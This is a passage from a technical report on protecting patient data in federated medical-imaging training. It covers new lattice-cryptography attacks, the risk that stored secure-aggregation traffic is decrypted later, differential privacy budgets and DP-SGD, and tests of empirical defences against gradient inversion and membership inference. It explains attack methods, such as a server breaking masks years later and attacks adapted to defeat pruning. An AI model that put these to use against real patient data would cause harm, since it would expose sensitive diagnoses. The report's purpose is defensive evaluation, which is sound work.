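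*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), is the most careful evaluation. It concentrates on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards for encryption and signatures that are meant to resist quantum computers. The new attack on these standards would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks that use ordinary computers, although CIRG notes that other recent work has made such attacks slightly faster on this kind of lattice.

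The attack matters because of how its cost grows. For polynomials with n coefficients, the running time is roughly

n^(c · log n)

for some constant c, if the number of polynomials in each component of the key stays fixed. This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the improvement appears only when n is extremely large, while the standards use 256, 512 or 1,024.

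CIRG does not discuss homomorphic encryption, but its analysis suggests that the attack is more relevant there than to the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The new attack improves relative to older ones as n increases. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by using more polynomials, whereas homomorphic encryption usually increases n. The traffic example has 8,192 coefficients, 32 times as many. Ryan adds that the size of the numbers and of the random errors strongly affects whether an attack succeeds, and homomorphic schemes differ from the standards in both.

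This does not mean that anyone can decrypt a hospital's updates today. It is unknown whether the new attack beats older ones at the sizes that homomorphic encryption uses, or how far researchers will improve it. CIRG expects improvements soon and recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly. A hospital federation could follow this advice by asking its software supplier which scheme and settings it uses and whether it can change them between rounds.

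### The undisclosed weaknesses and recorded updates

A separate announcement on 5 December 2026 may matter more for masking. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

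In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as strong evidence that encryption is not about to collapse, but notes that the companies still recommend moving to post-quantum methods faster. The companies plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027.

Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype used Diffie–Hellman on the P-256 elliptic curve, a widely used method that is not post-quantum. Only the group that knows the details can say whether this method is among the weakened algorithms. Even if it is not, a large enough quantum computer could break it.

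An honest-but-curious server could exploit such a break because it receives all the public keys and masked updates during a normal round. Its operator could store them until someone can compute the hospitals' shared secrets from their public keys, then regenerate the masks for each pair and subtract them. The second masks would not protect the updates, since the server already reconstructs them for every hospital that completes the round. The operator would then have each hospital's separate update from every stored round, including rounds from years earlier.

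The operator would still need gradient inversion or membership inference to learn about patients from those updates, but these attacks will probably have improved too. A genome or an HIV diagnosis can remain sensitive for a lifetime, although an X-ray from 2026 may matter less in 2046. The operator can reduce the risk by deleting masked updates after each round, but the hospitals can't verify from outside that it has kept a promise to do so.

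Hospitals can protect future rounds by agreeing on their secrets with both an elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM, then combining the two results. An attacker would have to break both to find the masks. CIRG encourages such combinations in general. Ryan says ML-KEM is already in most web browsers and servers, but warns that rushed changes to cryptographic systems can introduce mistakes.

Another option is to exchange long random keys in person, which would be impractical for thousands of phones but is feasible for five hospitals because they form only ten pairs. The hospitals could generate the masks from these keys, leaving no public keys for an attacker to break. They would also have to use such keys to encrypt the shares they pass through the server, and the pseudorandom generator would still have to be secure. Neither option protects masked updates that a server has already recorded.

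## Adding noise with differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides which hospital sent which update, but the sum and the finished model can still reveal facts about patients. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what the hospitals release. The training software meets this limit by capping each record's influence and adding random noise. If a hospital adds the noise before it sends an update, the noise still protects the server's recorded copy if someone later breaks the encryption.

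### What epsilon limits

Suppose hospital E trains once on all 200 of its X-rays, a dataset called D, and once on the same dataset without one patient's X-ray, called D′. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires every possible result to be almost equally likely in both cases. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, give the standard definition:

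Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure and S is any set of possible results. The limit applies to every pair of datasets that differ in one record, whichever of the two comes first. At an epsilon (ε) of 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including a patient's X-ray can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance, delta (δ). Researchers often set delta near one divided by the number of records. For E that would be 0.005, which seems too large, so a value such as 0.00001 is better.

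Epsilon also limits how much an attacker's beliefs can change. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour is among E's tuberculosis patients. Leaving delta aside, everything E releases can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% at an epsilon of 1 and about 17% at an epsilon of 3. At an epsilon of 10, the limit is 99.6%.

The limit on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let S be all the results for which an attack answers "member". Their probability is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the data and its false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not, so

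TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

| Epsilon | Most members an attack can find at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 2% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 10% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Once epsilon passes 4.6, differential privacy puts almost no limit on an attack's true positive rate at 1% false positives, because the bound multiplies the false positive rate by e^epsilon, and e^4.6 is about 100. De Carvalho Bertoli's attack failed at an epsilon of 10 in the NIST soybean test, but a failure at that epsilon is mostly an empirical finding about the attack.

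An auditor who knows exactly how the noise was produced can sometimes calculate a tighter limit on an attack's success than epsilon and delta alone give. For a single release with Gaussian noise, an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 0.00001, an attack can identify at most about 37% of members at a 1% false positive rate, which is still far too many for a tuberculosis clinic.

### One step of private training

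The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It computes a separate gradient for each image and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise and divides by the batch size B:

g̃ᵢ = gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

ĝ = (1/B) · (Σᵢ g̃ᵢ + noise)

The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of σ·C, where σ is the noise multiplier. Here is a batch of three images for a network with two weights, with C set to 1:

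| Image | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Q | (3.0, 4.0) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| R | (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Sum | (3.9, 3.6) | | (1.5, 0.4) |

With a noise multiplier of 1, the noise might be +0.7 and −1.1, which turns the clipped sum into (2.2, −0.7). Removing image Q would shift the original sum by a distance of 5, but it shifts the clipped sum by only 1, which noise of this size can plausibly hide. Any later calculation that uses only the noisy result, such as averaging it with other hospitals' updates, keeps the same privacy guarantee.

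DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each image, so it doesn't work with batch normalization, which mixes information from all the images in a batch. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues instead used group normalization, which rescales signals within each image. As a side benefit, the hospital then has no running batch statistics to send.

### Why the noise cannot follow the update's size

A federation might skip the clipping and set the noise's standard deviation to 10% of the update's size. Suppose one weight changes by 0.010 when E trains without an unusual X-ray and by 0.050 when E includes it. The standard deviation is then 0.001 without the X-ray and 0.005 with it. If the server receives a change of 0.048, it can rule out that E trained without the X-ray, because 0.048 is 38 standard deviations from 0.010.

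A more unusual X-ray could widen the gap further. Without clipping, one patient's effect has no limit, so no finite epsilon describes the result. The amount of noise also depends on the patient it is supposed to hide. Such noise may still hinder some attacks, but finding out which ones requires testing.

A stated epsilon therefore means little without the clipping limit, noise multiplier, delta and accounting method. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 medical studies and found that they reported these details inconsistently. Of the nine federated studies they list as using DP-SGD, five give no accounting method, including the one by Hatamizadeh and colleagues.

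### Counting the loss over all steps

Every training step reveals a little more about the patients, so the hospital has to track the total privacy loss with software called a privacy accountant. *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) uses an accountant in which the privacy loss from one step is proportional to q²/σ², where q is the sampling rate (the batch size divided by the number of training images) and σ is the noise multiplier. The noise multiplier needed for a strict epsilon over T steps therefore grows roughly in proportion to q·√T.

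This puts small hospitals at a disadvantage. Suppose hospitals A and E each train for 20 rounds of five epochs, with a batch size of 32:

| | Hospital A | Hospital E |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 20,000 | 200 |
| Sampling rate q | 0.0016 | 0.16 |
| Steps T | 62,500 | 625 |
| q·√T | 0.4 | 4 |
| Noise multiplier for ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 | about 1.7 | about 15 |

Each of E's images is a hundred times as likely to appear in a given batch, so a batch reveals more about it. E takes fewer steps, which partly offsets this, but it still needs about nine times as much noise per step. A also takes a hundred times as many steps, so its noise averages out more. A's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore roughly a hundred times E's, in line with their sizes. Ziller and colleagues add that small datasets often need more epochs, which raises the noise further.

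The calculation assumes that the software draws each image at random, with probability q, at every step. Ordinary training works through a shuffled list instead, which breaks this assumption. A hospital also can't claim a smaller epsilon by picking an earlier version of the model after training, because the server has already received the later versions and the choice depended on the completed run.

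### Who adds the noise

| Where the noise enters | What the server receives | Protection from the server |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital adds all the noise its own update needs | Noisy updates | Yes |
| The server adds noise after averaging | Exact updates | None |
| Each hospital adds a share, under secure aggregation | A noisy sum | Yes, if the masks hold and enough hospitals are honest |

Noise added by the server protects patients only from people who see the model afterward, such as other hospitals and outside users. An honest-but-curious server can add the noise as agreed and still attack the original updates.

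If each hospital adds all the noise its own update needs, it doesn't have to trust anyone else, but the model loses more accuracy than if the hospitals split the noise. Suppose the sum of the five updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. If every hospital adds that much, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 10 × √5, or about 22. Splitting the noise so that each hospital adds 10 / √5, or about 4.5, brings the standard deviation in the sum down to 10.

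If A colludes with the server by revealing its share of the noise, the remaining noise is only about 8.9. The hospitals can prepare for one colluder by adding 5 each, since the other four shares still combine to 10. They must also plan for a hospital that drops out, because its share of the noise will be missing. If someone later breaks the masks, each recorded update is protected only by its own share of the noise.

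Shares let E's patients hide among all 32,000 images instead of 200. All five hospitals could draw each image with the same probability, 0.0016, and E would need no more noise than A. But the privacy calculation is simple only if each hospital sends one clipped sum per round. After several local steps, one image has also influenced the gradients of other images, and clipping each step doesn't tightly limit the combined effect.

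Training would then take 625 rounds per epoch. At 44 megabytes per upload, each hospital would send about 27 gigabytes in that time. If the hospitals trained only the last layer, each would send only a few megabytes per epoch.

Whichever method the hospitals choose, the differential privacy guarantee covers only information that has noise in it, so it does not cover exact record counts, evaluation scores or execution logs.

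### One image, one patient or one hospital

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and most imaging studies count each image as a record. If a patient has k images, removing the patient changes k records, so the limit becomes

ε for the patient ≤ k × ε for one image

If epsilon is 1 per image, a patient with four X-rays has a weaker guarantee, with an epsilon of 4 and a larger delta. The share of such patients that an attack could find at 1% false positives rises from 2.7% to about 55%. Four X-rays is typical. The chest X-ray collection that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used in 2024 has 193,311 images from 45,016 patients, or about 4.3 each. Their guarantee for that collection applies per image, but their guarantee for pancreatic CT scans applies per patient because each patient had only one scan.

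In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) explain that a patient-level guarantee would require software to sample all of a patient's X-rays together and clip their combined gradient. Their software samples images and clips their gradients individually, and one of their five datasets has no patient identifiers. A hospital has the identifiers, so it could group X-rays by patient, but it would have fewer records to hide each patient among.

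Patients who attend more than one hospital get a weaker privacy guarantee. If hospitals A and B each train with an epsilon of 3 per patient, someone in both datasets has a combined epsilon of 6. The hospitals could agree on a combined limit in advance, even if they can't compare patient lists.

Protecting a whole hospital means hiding whether it took part, and five participants are too few for that. If the federation clips each hospital's entire update to a length of 1, the sum has a length of at most 5, but a single round at an epsilon of 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 3.7 on every weight. With 10,000 phones instead of five hospitals, the sum could be 2,000 times as long with the same noise. Protecting each patient is therefore a more realistic aim for hospitals.

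### What the noise costs in accuracy

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that medical models, especially for imaging, usually remain clinically acceptable at an epsilon near 10 but often lose a lot of accuracy near 1. Results vary between tasks. In one study of skin photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at an epsilon of 10 and to about 43% at 3. Although the pancreatic CT collection had only 1,625 scans in total, the AUC fell only slightly at an epsilon of 8, from 99.7% to 99.3%. At an epsilon of 0.5, the AUC fell to 92%.

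The 2026 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues is much larger, with 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained a modern classifier to recognise five findings and varied the weights it started from. These are AUCs averaged over the datasets, where 50% is no better than guessing:

| Starting weights | No noise | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9% | 52.9% | 52.1% |
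| Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 84.6% | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| Unlabelled web images (DINOv3) | 85.7% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1% | 83.0% | 82.1% |
| Chest X-rays, with private pretraining | 84.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% |

Pretraining on X-rays helps a lot when noise is added but hardly at all without it, probably because a pretrained model has less to learn from the noisy gradients. After this pretraining, tightening epsilon from 9 to 1 lowers performance by only about one further point. *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The score of a model pretrained on the MIMIC collection of hospital X-rays fell from 90.0% to 85.8% at an epsilon of 8.2, and then only to 83.9% at 0.7.

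Training fewer weights also helps, because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains. In 11 of 12 comparisons, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues got better results from LoRA than from training the whole network. On one large dataset, LoRA reduced the loss at an epsilon of 1 from 5.5 points to 2.5.

These results may be too favourable for a hospital federation. The pretrained X-ray model had already learned the same five findings, and in seven of the 100 private runs the model was at its best after just one epoch, so the private data sometimes added little. The smallest training set had 12,000 images, 60 times as many as hospital E has. The study also didn't test federated training.

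The X-rays used for pretraining are patient data too, which is why Ziller and colleagues rejected pretraining on non-public medical databases. The last row of the table shows a compromise in which the X-ray pretraining also used differential privacy, with an epsilon of about 7.9. It scored roughly five points lower than ordinary X-ray pretraining, but at an epsilon of 1 it still beat both kinds of pretraining on everyday pictures.

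### Smaller patient groups

Clipping and noise can harm small groups more than large ones. A network often fits an unusual image badly, so that image has a long gradient. Clipping shortens this gradient, as it did for image Q, but doesn't change the short gradients of typical images. The noise can then hide what remains of a signal that comes from only a few patients.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) found that private training mostly did not increase discrimination by age, sex or other illnesses, though difficult diagnoses and subgroups seemed to be worse affected. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites several studies in which DP-SGD widened the gaps for underrepresented groups. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five medical studies that checked for this, three of them by Tayebi Arasteh's group.

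In the 2026 study, models usually did worst on patients aged 70 or over. With X-ray pretraining, the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups grew from 3.9 points to 4.4 at an epsilon of 1. With ImageNet pretraining, the gap shrank from 6.6 to 6.2, but only because the model became bad for everyone. Its AUC for the worst group fell by 17.7 points. A federation should therefore check accuracy for its worst-served group as well as the gap. The study covered only age and sex, because the datasets don't record ethnicity.

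### Giving vulnerable images more noise

If some images leak more than others, a hospital might give those more noise and the rest less. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Sensitivity-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Medical Imaging*. Before training, each hospital attacks its own images by gradient inversion and measures the structural similarity (SSIM) between each reconstruction and the original. It then divides a total epsilon among the images:

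εᵢ = ε · exp(−α·Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−α·Rⱼ)

Rᵢ is the image's share of the total similarity, and α controls how strongly that share affects the image's budget. Suppose three images have similarities of 0.88, 0.65 and 0.47, which give shares of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.24. If the total epsilon is 3 and α is 1, the images receive budgets of about 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10. The image that leaks most gets the smallest budget and therefore the most noise.

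With ten simulated hospitals and a batch size of one, the method did better on COVID-19 X-rays than two existing methods with uniform noise:

| Epsilon | Accuracy, new method | Accuracy, uniform noise | SSIM, new method | SSIM, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 42–45% | 0.06 | 0.08–0.09 |
| 5 | 71% | 56–60% | 0.26 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 10 | 90% | 86–87% | 0.47 | 0.53–0.54 |

However, the formal guarantee is doubtful. The hospital chooses each image's noise by examining that image and comparing it with the others, so the noise levels depend on private data, and the proof does not account for this. The proof also adds up the budgets of different images but does not count training steps, although privacy losses accumulate when training uses the same image repeatedly. The experiment supports the method as a defence against one kind of attack, but its epsilon values may not be comparable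 with those of other studies.

### The dispute over very large epsilon

Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals should use differential privacy even if only an enormous epsilon is practical. They trained models from scratch on three datasets: RadImageNet, with 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images; HAM10000, with about 10,000 skin photographs; and MSD Liver, with 131 CT scans. In the first two rows, 0% is no better than guessing and 100% is a perfect score. The last two rows show how much the model's outline overlaps with the expert's.

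| Task | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Very large ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, diagnosis | 71.8% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% (ε = 10¹²) |
| HAM10000, urgent treatment | 51.7% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 52.0% (ε = 10⁹) |
| MSD Liver, liver outline | 91.6% | 42.8% | 74.7% | 91.2% (ε = 10⁹) |
| MSD Liver, tumour outline | 28.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 29.7% (ε = 10⁹) |

They then simulated a malicious server that inserts extra layers to copy the input, much as MedLeak does, and sets the batch size to one. Without noise, the server reconstructed nearly every image perfectly. At the very large epsilons in the table, no reconstruction exceeded an SSIM of 0.8, their threshold for success. Protection eventually broke down, and at an epsilon of 10¹⁵, 39% of the liver images were reconstructed with an SSIM error of 10% or less.

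An epsilon of one billion gives almost no formal guarantee of privacy, but it can still block reconstruction. The preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023) describes it as e^999,999,999 times "less private" than an epsilon of 1. On HAM10000, that epsilon corresponded to a noise multiplier of 0.02, and a rough calculation shows why this can be enough. Suppose an image's clipped gradient, of length C, is spread evenly over the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18. Each weight's part is only about 0.0003·C, so noise of 0.02·C is about 66 times as large, and the attacker can't read the pixels from the noisy gradient.

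The noise that ruins a reconstruction does not hide whether a known image was used in training. Someone who already has the image can compute its gradient and compare it with the update across all 11 million weights at once. The image shifts the result by C, which is 50 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.02·C.

The case for a large epsilon depends on how much it matters if an attacker learns that a patient's record was in the training data. Ziller and colleagues consider this attack, called membership inference, to be of very low practical relevance, because an attacker who already has the record gains little from it. They conclude that "not using DP at all is negligent". Their view of membership inference is reasonable for a general collection of chest X-rays, but wrong for a tuberculosis clinic, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

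The 0% results also don't guarantee protection against reconstruction. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may come closer to the theoretical maximum, which is 100% at these epsilons, and warn against treating their results as permission to use any epsilon. They scored each image by its best single reconstruction, but an attacker could average many noisy copies or clean them up with a diffusion model trained on medical images. A reconstruction with an SSIM below 0.8 might also still show a pacemaker or a name.

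Zheng and colleagues' results are weak evidence against Ziller and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues added uniform noise at an epsilon of 10 and still got an SSIM of about 0.54. Their unprotected X-rays typically scored 0.5 to 0.6, so the noise seems to have made little difference. But none of those scores would count as a success under the 0.8 threshold, and in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' test an average chest X-ray scored 0.37 without any information about the patient. There are also doubts about how Zheng and colleagues count epsilon.

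A federation with a large dataset can choose a setting between these extremes. On RadImageNet, an epsilon of 8 lowered performance by about three points and limited even a worst-case attacker to reconstructing 0.04% of the images. On the 131 liver scans, the same epsilon let such an attacker reconstruct up to 18%, so a hospital of E's size can't rely on this setting.

Adding noise at a very large epsilon makes reconstruction harder with little loss of accuracy. A federation that would otherwise add no noise should do this, as long as nobody presents it to patients as a guarantee of privacy. Where the mere presence of a patient's data in the training set is sensitive, the hospitals need an epsilon of roughly 1 to 3 for each patient. The 2026 chest X-ray results suggest that a model pretrained on X-rays performs almost as well in this range as at an epsilon of 9. Hospital E is unlikely to train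 a useful model under that limit if it must add all the noise itself, so its best option is to use secure aggregation, with each of the five hospitals adding part of the noise.

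## Judging defences that come without a guarantee

Noise at an epsilon of one billion can stop known reconstruction attacks but guarantees almost no protection against better ones. Researchers have proposed many other defences of this kind, which they call empirical because the evidence for them consists of failed attacks. Most reduce accuracy less than strong differential privacy does. A hospital considering one needs to know how hard anyone has tried to break it.

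### What the defences change

The easiest defences to adopt change only how a hospital trains. Larger batches and more local steps mix more patients' data into each update, and withholding batch normalization statistics keeps a summary of the batch from the attacker. Another proposal varies the learning rate at random. Luo, Yau and Song (2025) point out in *SVDefense* that this doesn't stop attacks based on cosine similarity, because it changes the update's length but not its direction.

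The same settings can protect some hospitals less than others. When Luo and colleagues attacked batches of ten handwritten digits, the reconstructions improved as the client's data became more unevenly divided among the classes. If this also holds for X-rays, a tuberculosis clinic such as hospital E needs stricter settings than a general hospital.

Other defences alter the update after training. Pruning sets its smallest entries to zero, and compression stores the entries less precisely. Soteria removes the entries in the last fully connected layer that reveal most about a training image's features.

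A hospital can also alter its training data by adding noise to images, blending images from several patients or substituting synthetic ones. The update is then computed from the altered images, so a perfect attack would recover those. Such a defence therefore protects patients only if the altered images are safe to disclose. *ARES* reports an attack on small photographs that the client had randomly transformed before training. The attack recovered the transformed versions almost exactly, with a PSNR of 86.8 decibels.

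### Four proposals tested on medical images

Das, Amini and Wu (2023), in *Privacy Risks Analysis and Mitigation in Federated Learning for Medical Images*, gave an early warning that random noise can protect some kinds of medical images much less than others. They used their test framework, MedPFL, to add noise to the gradients from skin photographs, COVID-19 X-rays and brain scans, all shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The weakest noise reduced the SSIM of reconstructed skin images to 0.02, but reconstructed X-rays still scored 0.98 at that level and 0.46 with four times as much noise.

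The 0.98 for X-rays probably comes from a few images that were easy to attack, because the attack averaged 0.55 over 100 X-rays without noise, and noise should not make an attack better. Das and colleagues also report no accuracy loss. Their results still suggest that a hospital should not choose a noise level using one kind of image and assume it works on another.

In *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) have each hospital imitate an attack on its own training images, using an image generator called a "shadow model" to try to reconstruct them. The software adds the most noise where the reconstruction is closest to the original, and less in the areas the classifier relies on. The hospital then trains on the noisy images. They tested the defence with the same nine-client split as Hatamizadeh and colleagues' chest X-ray study.

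Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks for Biomedical Images via Learnable Data Perturbation*, build an opponent into the classifier instead. The network's early layers turn each image into features, and the software adds noise to them. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from the noisy features, while the rest of the network trains on a loss that penalises the decoder's success:

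loss = classification loss + α · |r|

Here r is the correlation between the original and rebuilt images, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, describe many update defences with one formula, g′ = C(g, x). The function C turns the true gradient g, and sometimes the data x, into the gradient the hospital sends. Noise, pruning and Soteria are different choices of C. A good choice should let training reach nearly the same loss as it would without the defence, and any image that would produce g′ should be far from the patient's. According to their analysis, fixed noise fails the loss requirement because gradients shrink during training while the noise does not. They find that pruning meets the loss requirement but does not reliably keep those images far from the patient's.

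The paper's own defence, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the gradient and keeps the angle between the true and noisy gradients constant. If the true gradient is (3, 4) and the cosine of that angle is 0.1, the noise must be about ten times as long as the gradient, for example (−39.8, 29.8). The hospital then sends (−36.8, 33.8), which points almost entirely in a random direction. Over many steps, however, the noise tends to cancel out while the contributions of the true gradients add up.

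| Defence | Images | Attack | Likeness without and with defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPFL, strongest noise | COVID-19 X-rays | Gradient matching | SSIM 0.55, then 0.46 | Not reported |
| Shadow model | Chest X-rays | Image generator | SSIM 0.486, then 0.286 | F1 from 0.978 to 0.967 |
| Shadow model | Photographs of the retina | Image generator | SSIM 0.411, then 0.245 | F1 from 0.870 to 0.861 |
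| Learned perturbation | Blood cells, 28 × 28 pixels | Cosine matching | PSNR 6.0–6.6 with defence | Accuracy stays around 90% |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | Chest X-rays | CI-Net, a newer generative attack | SSIM 0.951, then 0.058 | Accuracy from 91.2% to 89.3% |

F1 combines the share of a model's positive findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The shadow model's effect on performance varied during training. Performance fell by about 3% late in training, when the shadow model's noise was strongest.

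On blood cells, an older defence called BiDO allowed a PSNR of 7.0 to 11.2, depending on its settings. The difference between 6 and 7 means little for privacy, because a plain mid-grey rectangle scores at least 6.0 against any image. Scores this low show that the attack failed, but not which defence would better resist a stronger attack.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

An attack can fail only because it does not account for the defence. Suppose a hospital's gradient is (0.90, −0.05, 0.40, 0.02), and pruning turns it into (0.90, 0, 0.40, 0). An ordinary search scores the true image as a poor match, because that image produces −0.05 and 0.02 where the update has zeros. An adapted search prunes its own gradients in the same way, so the true image matches exactly again.

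Luo and colleagues tested five defences on handwritten digits in this way:

| Defence | PSNR, ordinary attack | PSNR, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning the smallest 90% | 12.9 | 36.1 |
| Pruning both extremes | 9.7 | 35.6 |
| Soteria | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| PRECODE | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| Censor | 8.2 | 16.4 |

When a reconstructed image has a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 35 decibels, the typical pixel error is less than 2% of the brightness range. PRECODE inserts a random component into the network, so the adapted attack searches for the random values together with the image. Censor replaces the gradient with one at right angles to it, but only in the first few epochs, because doing so throughout training would ruin the model. The attacker therefore waits until those epochs are over.

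Luo and colleagues suggest that an attacker might obtain the details by deceiving a hospital's staff. In many federations that would be unnecessary, because the server's operator helps set up the training software. Luo and colleagues left out defences that add noise to the gradient because the usual adaptation, averaging over many simulated random draws, does not help against them. This is a point in favour of noise over pruning.

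A newer attack can sometimes defeat a defence without being adapted to it. In Ren and Zhang's tests on chest X-rays, Soteria reduced the SSIM of cosine-matching reconstructions from 0.33 to 0.04, but the newer CI-Net attack still scored 0.96, slightly more than it did with no defence. The conditions favoured the attacker, with one local step on 16 images and a type of network known to leak easily.

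Ren and Zhang's safety requirement has the same weakness as a test with an attack that isn't adapted to the defence. The requirement is based on the distance between the patient's image and an image that would produce the altered gradient. A defence that doubled every gradient could meet it, although an attacker could undo the change by halving the update. All five attacks in their experiments were existing attacks that treat the update as an ordinary gradient, so NODE has not yet been tested against an attack that uses its known angle.

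Ren and Zhang also claim to prove that NODE gives the same protection as differential privacy, provided that no image's gradient exceeds a fixed multiple of the average gradient. This can't be right. At a cosine of 0.1, every NODE update is exactly ten times as long as the true gradient. If the gradient has length 5.0 without a certain patient and 5.2 with them, the updates have lengths 50 and 52. A server that can compute both possibilities can tell from the update's length whether the patient was included. NODE may still be a good defence against reconstruction, but it should not be assigned a differential privacy epsilon.

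The blood-cell defence raises a similar doubt. Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty increased the mean of their noise from 0.0001 to 10 with almost no effect on the reconstructions. A constant shift hides nothing, so the attack may have failed for another reason, perhaps because it did not simulate the extra term in the loss. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could learn how the defence works, and leave this to future research.

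Some designers do test their defences against adapted attacks. Bai and colleagues proposed a defence against membership inference in which several clients cooperate, and they tested it by letting the attacker target those clients' combined model. Three of the four attacks did about as badly as before. This is better evidence than most defences have, although designers are rarely the people most motivated to break their own defences.

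### The patients whom averages hide

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, describes a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which publishes whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on thousands of records, an attack finds almost no members, so the defence appears excellent. Adding more records makes it look even better, although that one person has no privacy.

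The same problem occurs in real models, but in a milder form. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack on a classifier of small photographs identified 4% of training photographs overall, but it detected the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time when that photograph was in the training set. Measuring this required training 20,000 models. The most exposed photographs had wrong labels, were ambiguous or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land. In hospital data, the most exposed records might belong to patients with rare anatomy or a mistaken diagnosis.

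Deleting the most exposed records is not a solution because it often exposes others. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) warns of this problem, which researchers call the privacy onion effect.

Aerni and colleagues attacked five empirical defences against membership inference, adapting the attack to each defence and targeting the most vulnerable records. Leakage was about ten times what standard tests had suggested. One of the defences trains the final model only on synthetic images, an approach some earlier papers had called private because the images looked unlike the originals. At similar accuracy, a well-tuned version of DP-SGD leaked less than any of the five, even with an epsilon too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The study's criticisms of the testing methods also apply to X-rays, but its rankings may not, because it used a single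 set of photographs and did not test federated learning.

Averages also hide differences between hospitals. The shadow model's scores are averaged over nine clients, but the model protected the client with one image less well than the others because it overfitted to that image.

### When the diagnosis stays readable

A reconstruction can look much less like the original overall but still preserve the medically important part. The shadow model reduced the SSIM of reconstructed chest X-rays to 0.286 across the whole image, but only from 0.788 to 0.507 in the areas that mattered most to the classifier, usually in or around the lungs. This is partly because the defence adds less noise there to preserve accuracy. SSIM also doesn't measure whether a radiologist could still see the disease.

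An attacker may not need to reconstruct an X-ray to learn the diagnosis. Adding noise to the image leaves its label unchanged, so the last layer's bias gradients can still reveal the diagnosis. Pruning doesn't reliably prevent this either, because those gradients may be large enough to be kept.

Jiang, Firouzi and Chakrabarty sensibly checked whether a classifier could recognise the reconstructed images. They report that the classifier's accuracy fell from 12.5% to 0% on photographs of ten kinds of object, where guessing gives 10%. But they attacked batches of eight images, and one image is 12.5% of a batch, so the improvement may rest on a single image.

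### Why cheap measures are still useful

Empirical defences still have some value. A hospital can choose one of the modern networks that resisted reconstruction in Valadi and colleagues' tests, without adding noise. Setting a minimum batch size and a minimum number of local steps adds almost no burden, and means that an honest-but-curious server needs a much better attack.

Many methods in computer security also lack a proof. Aerni and colleagues note that AES, a standard encryption method, has no proof of security. But cryptographers have tried to break AES for decades, while most defences for federated learning have been tested against only a few attacks, chosen by the defence's own designers.

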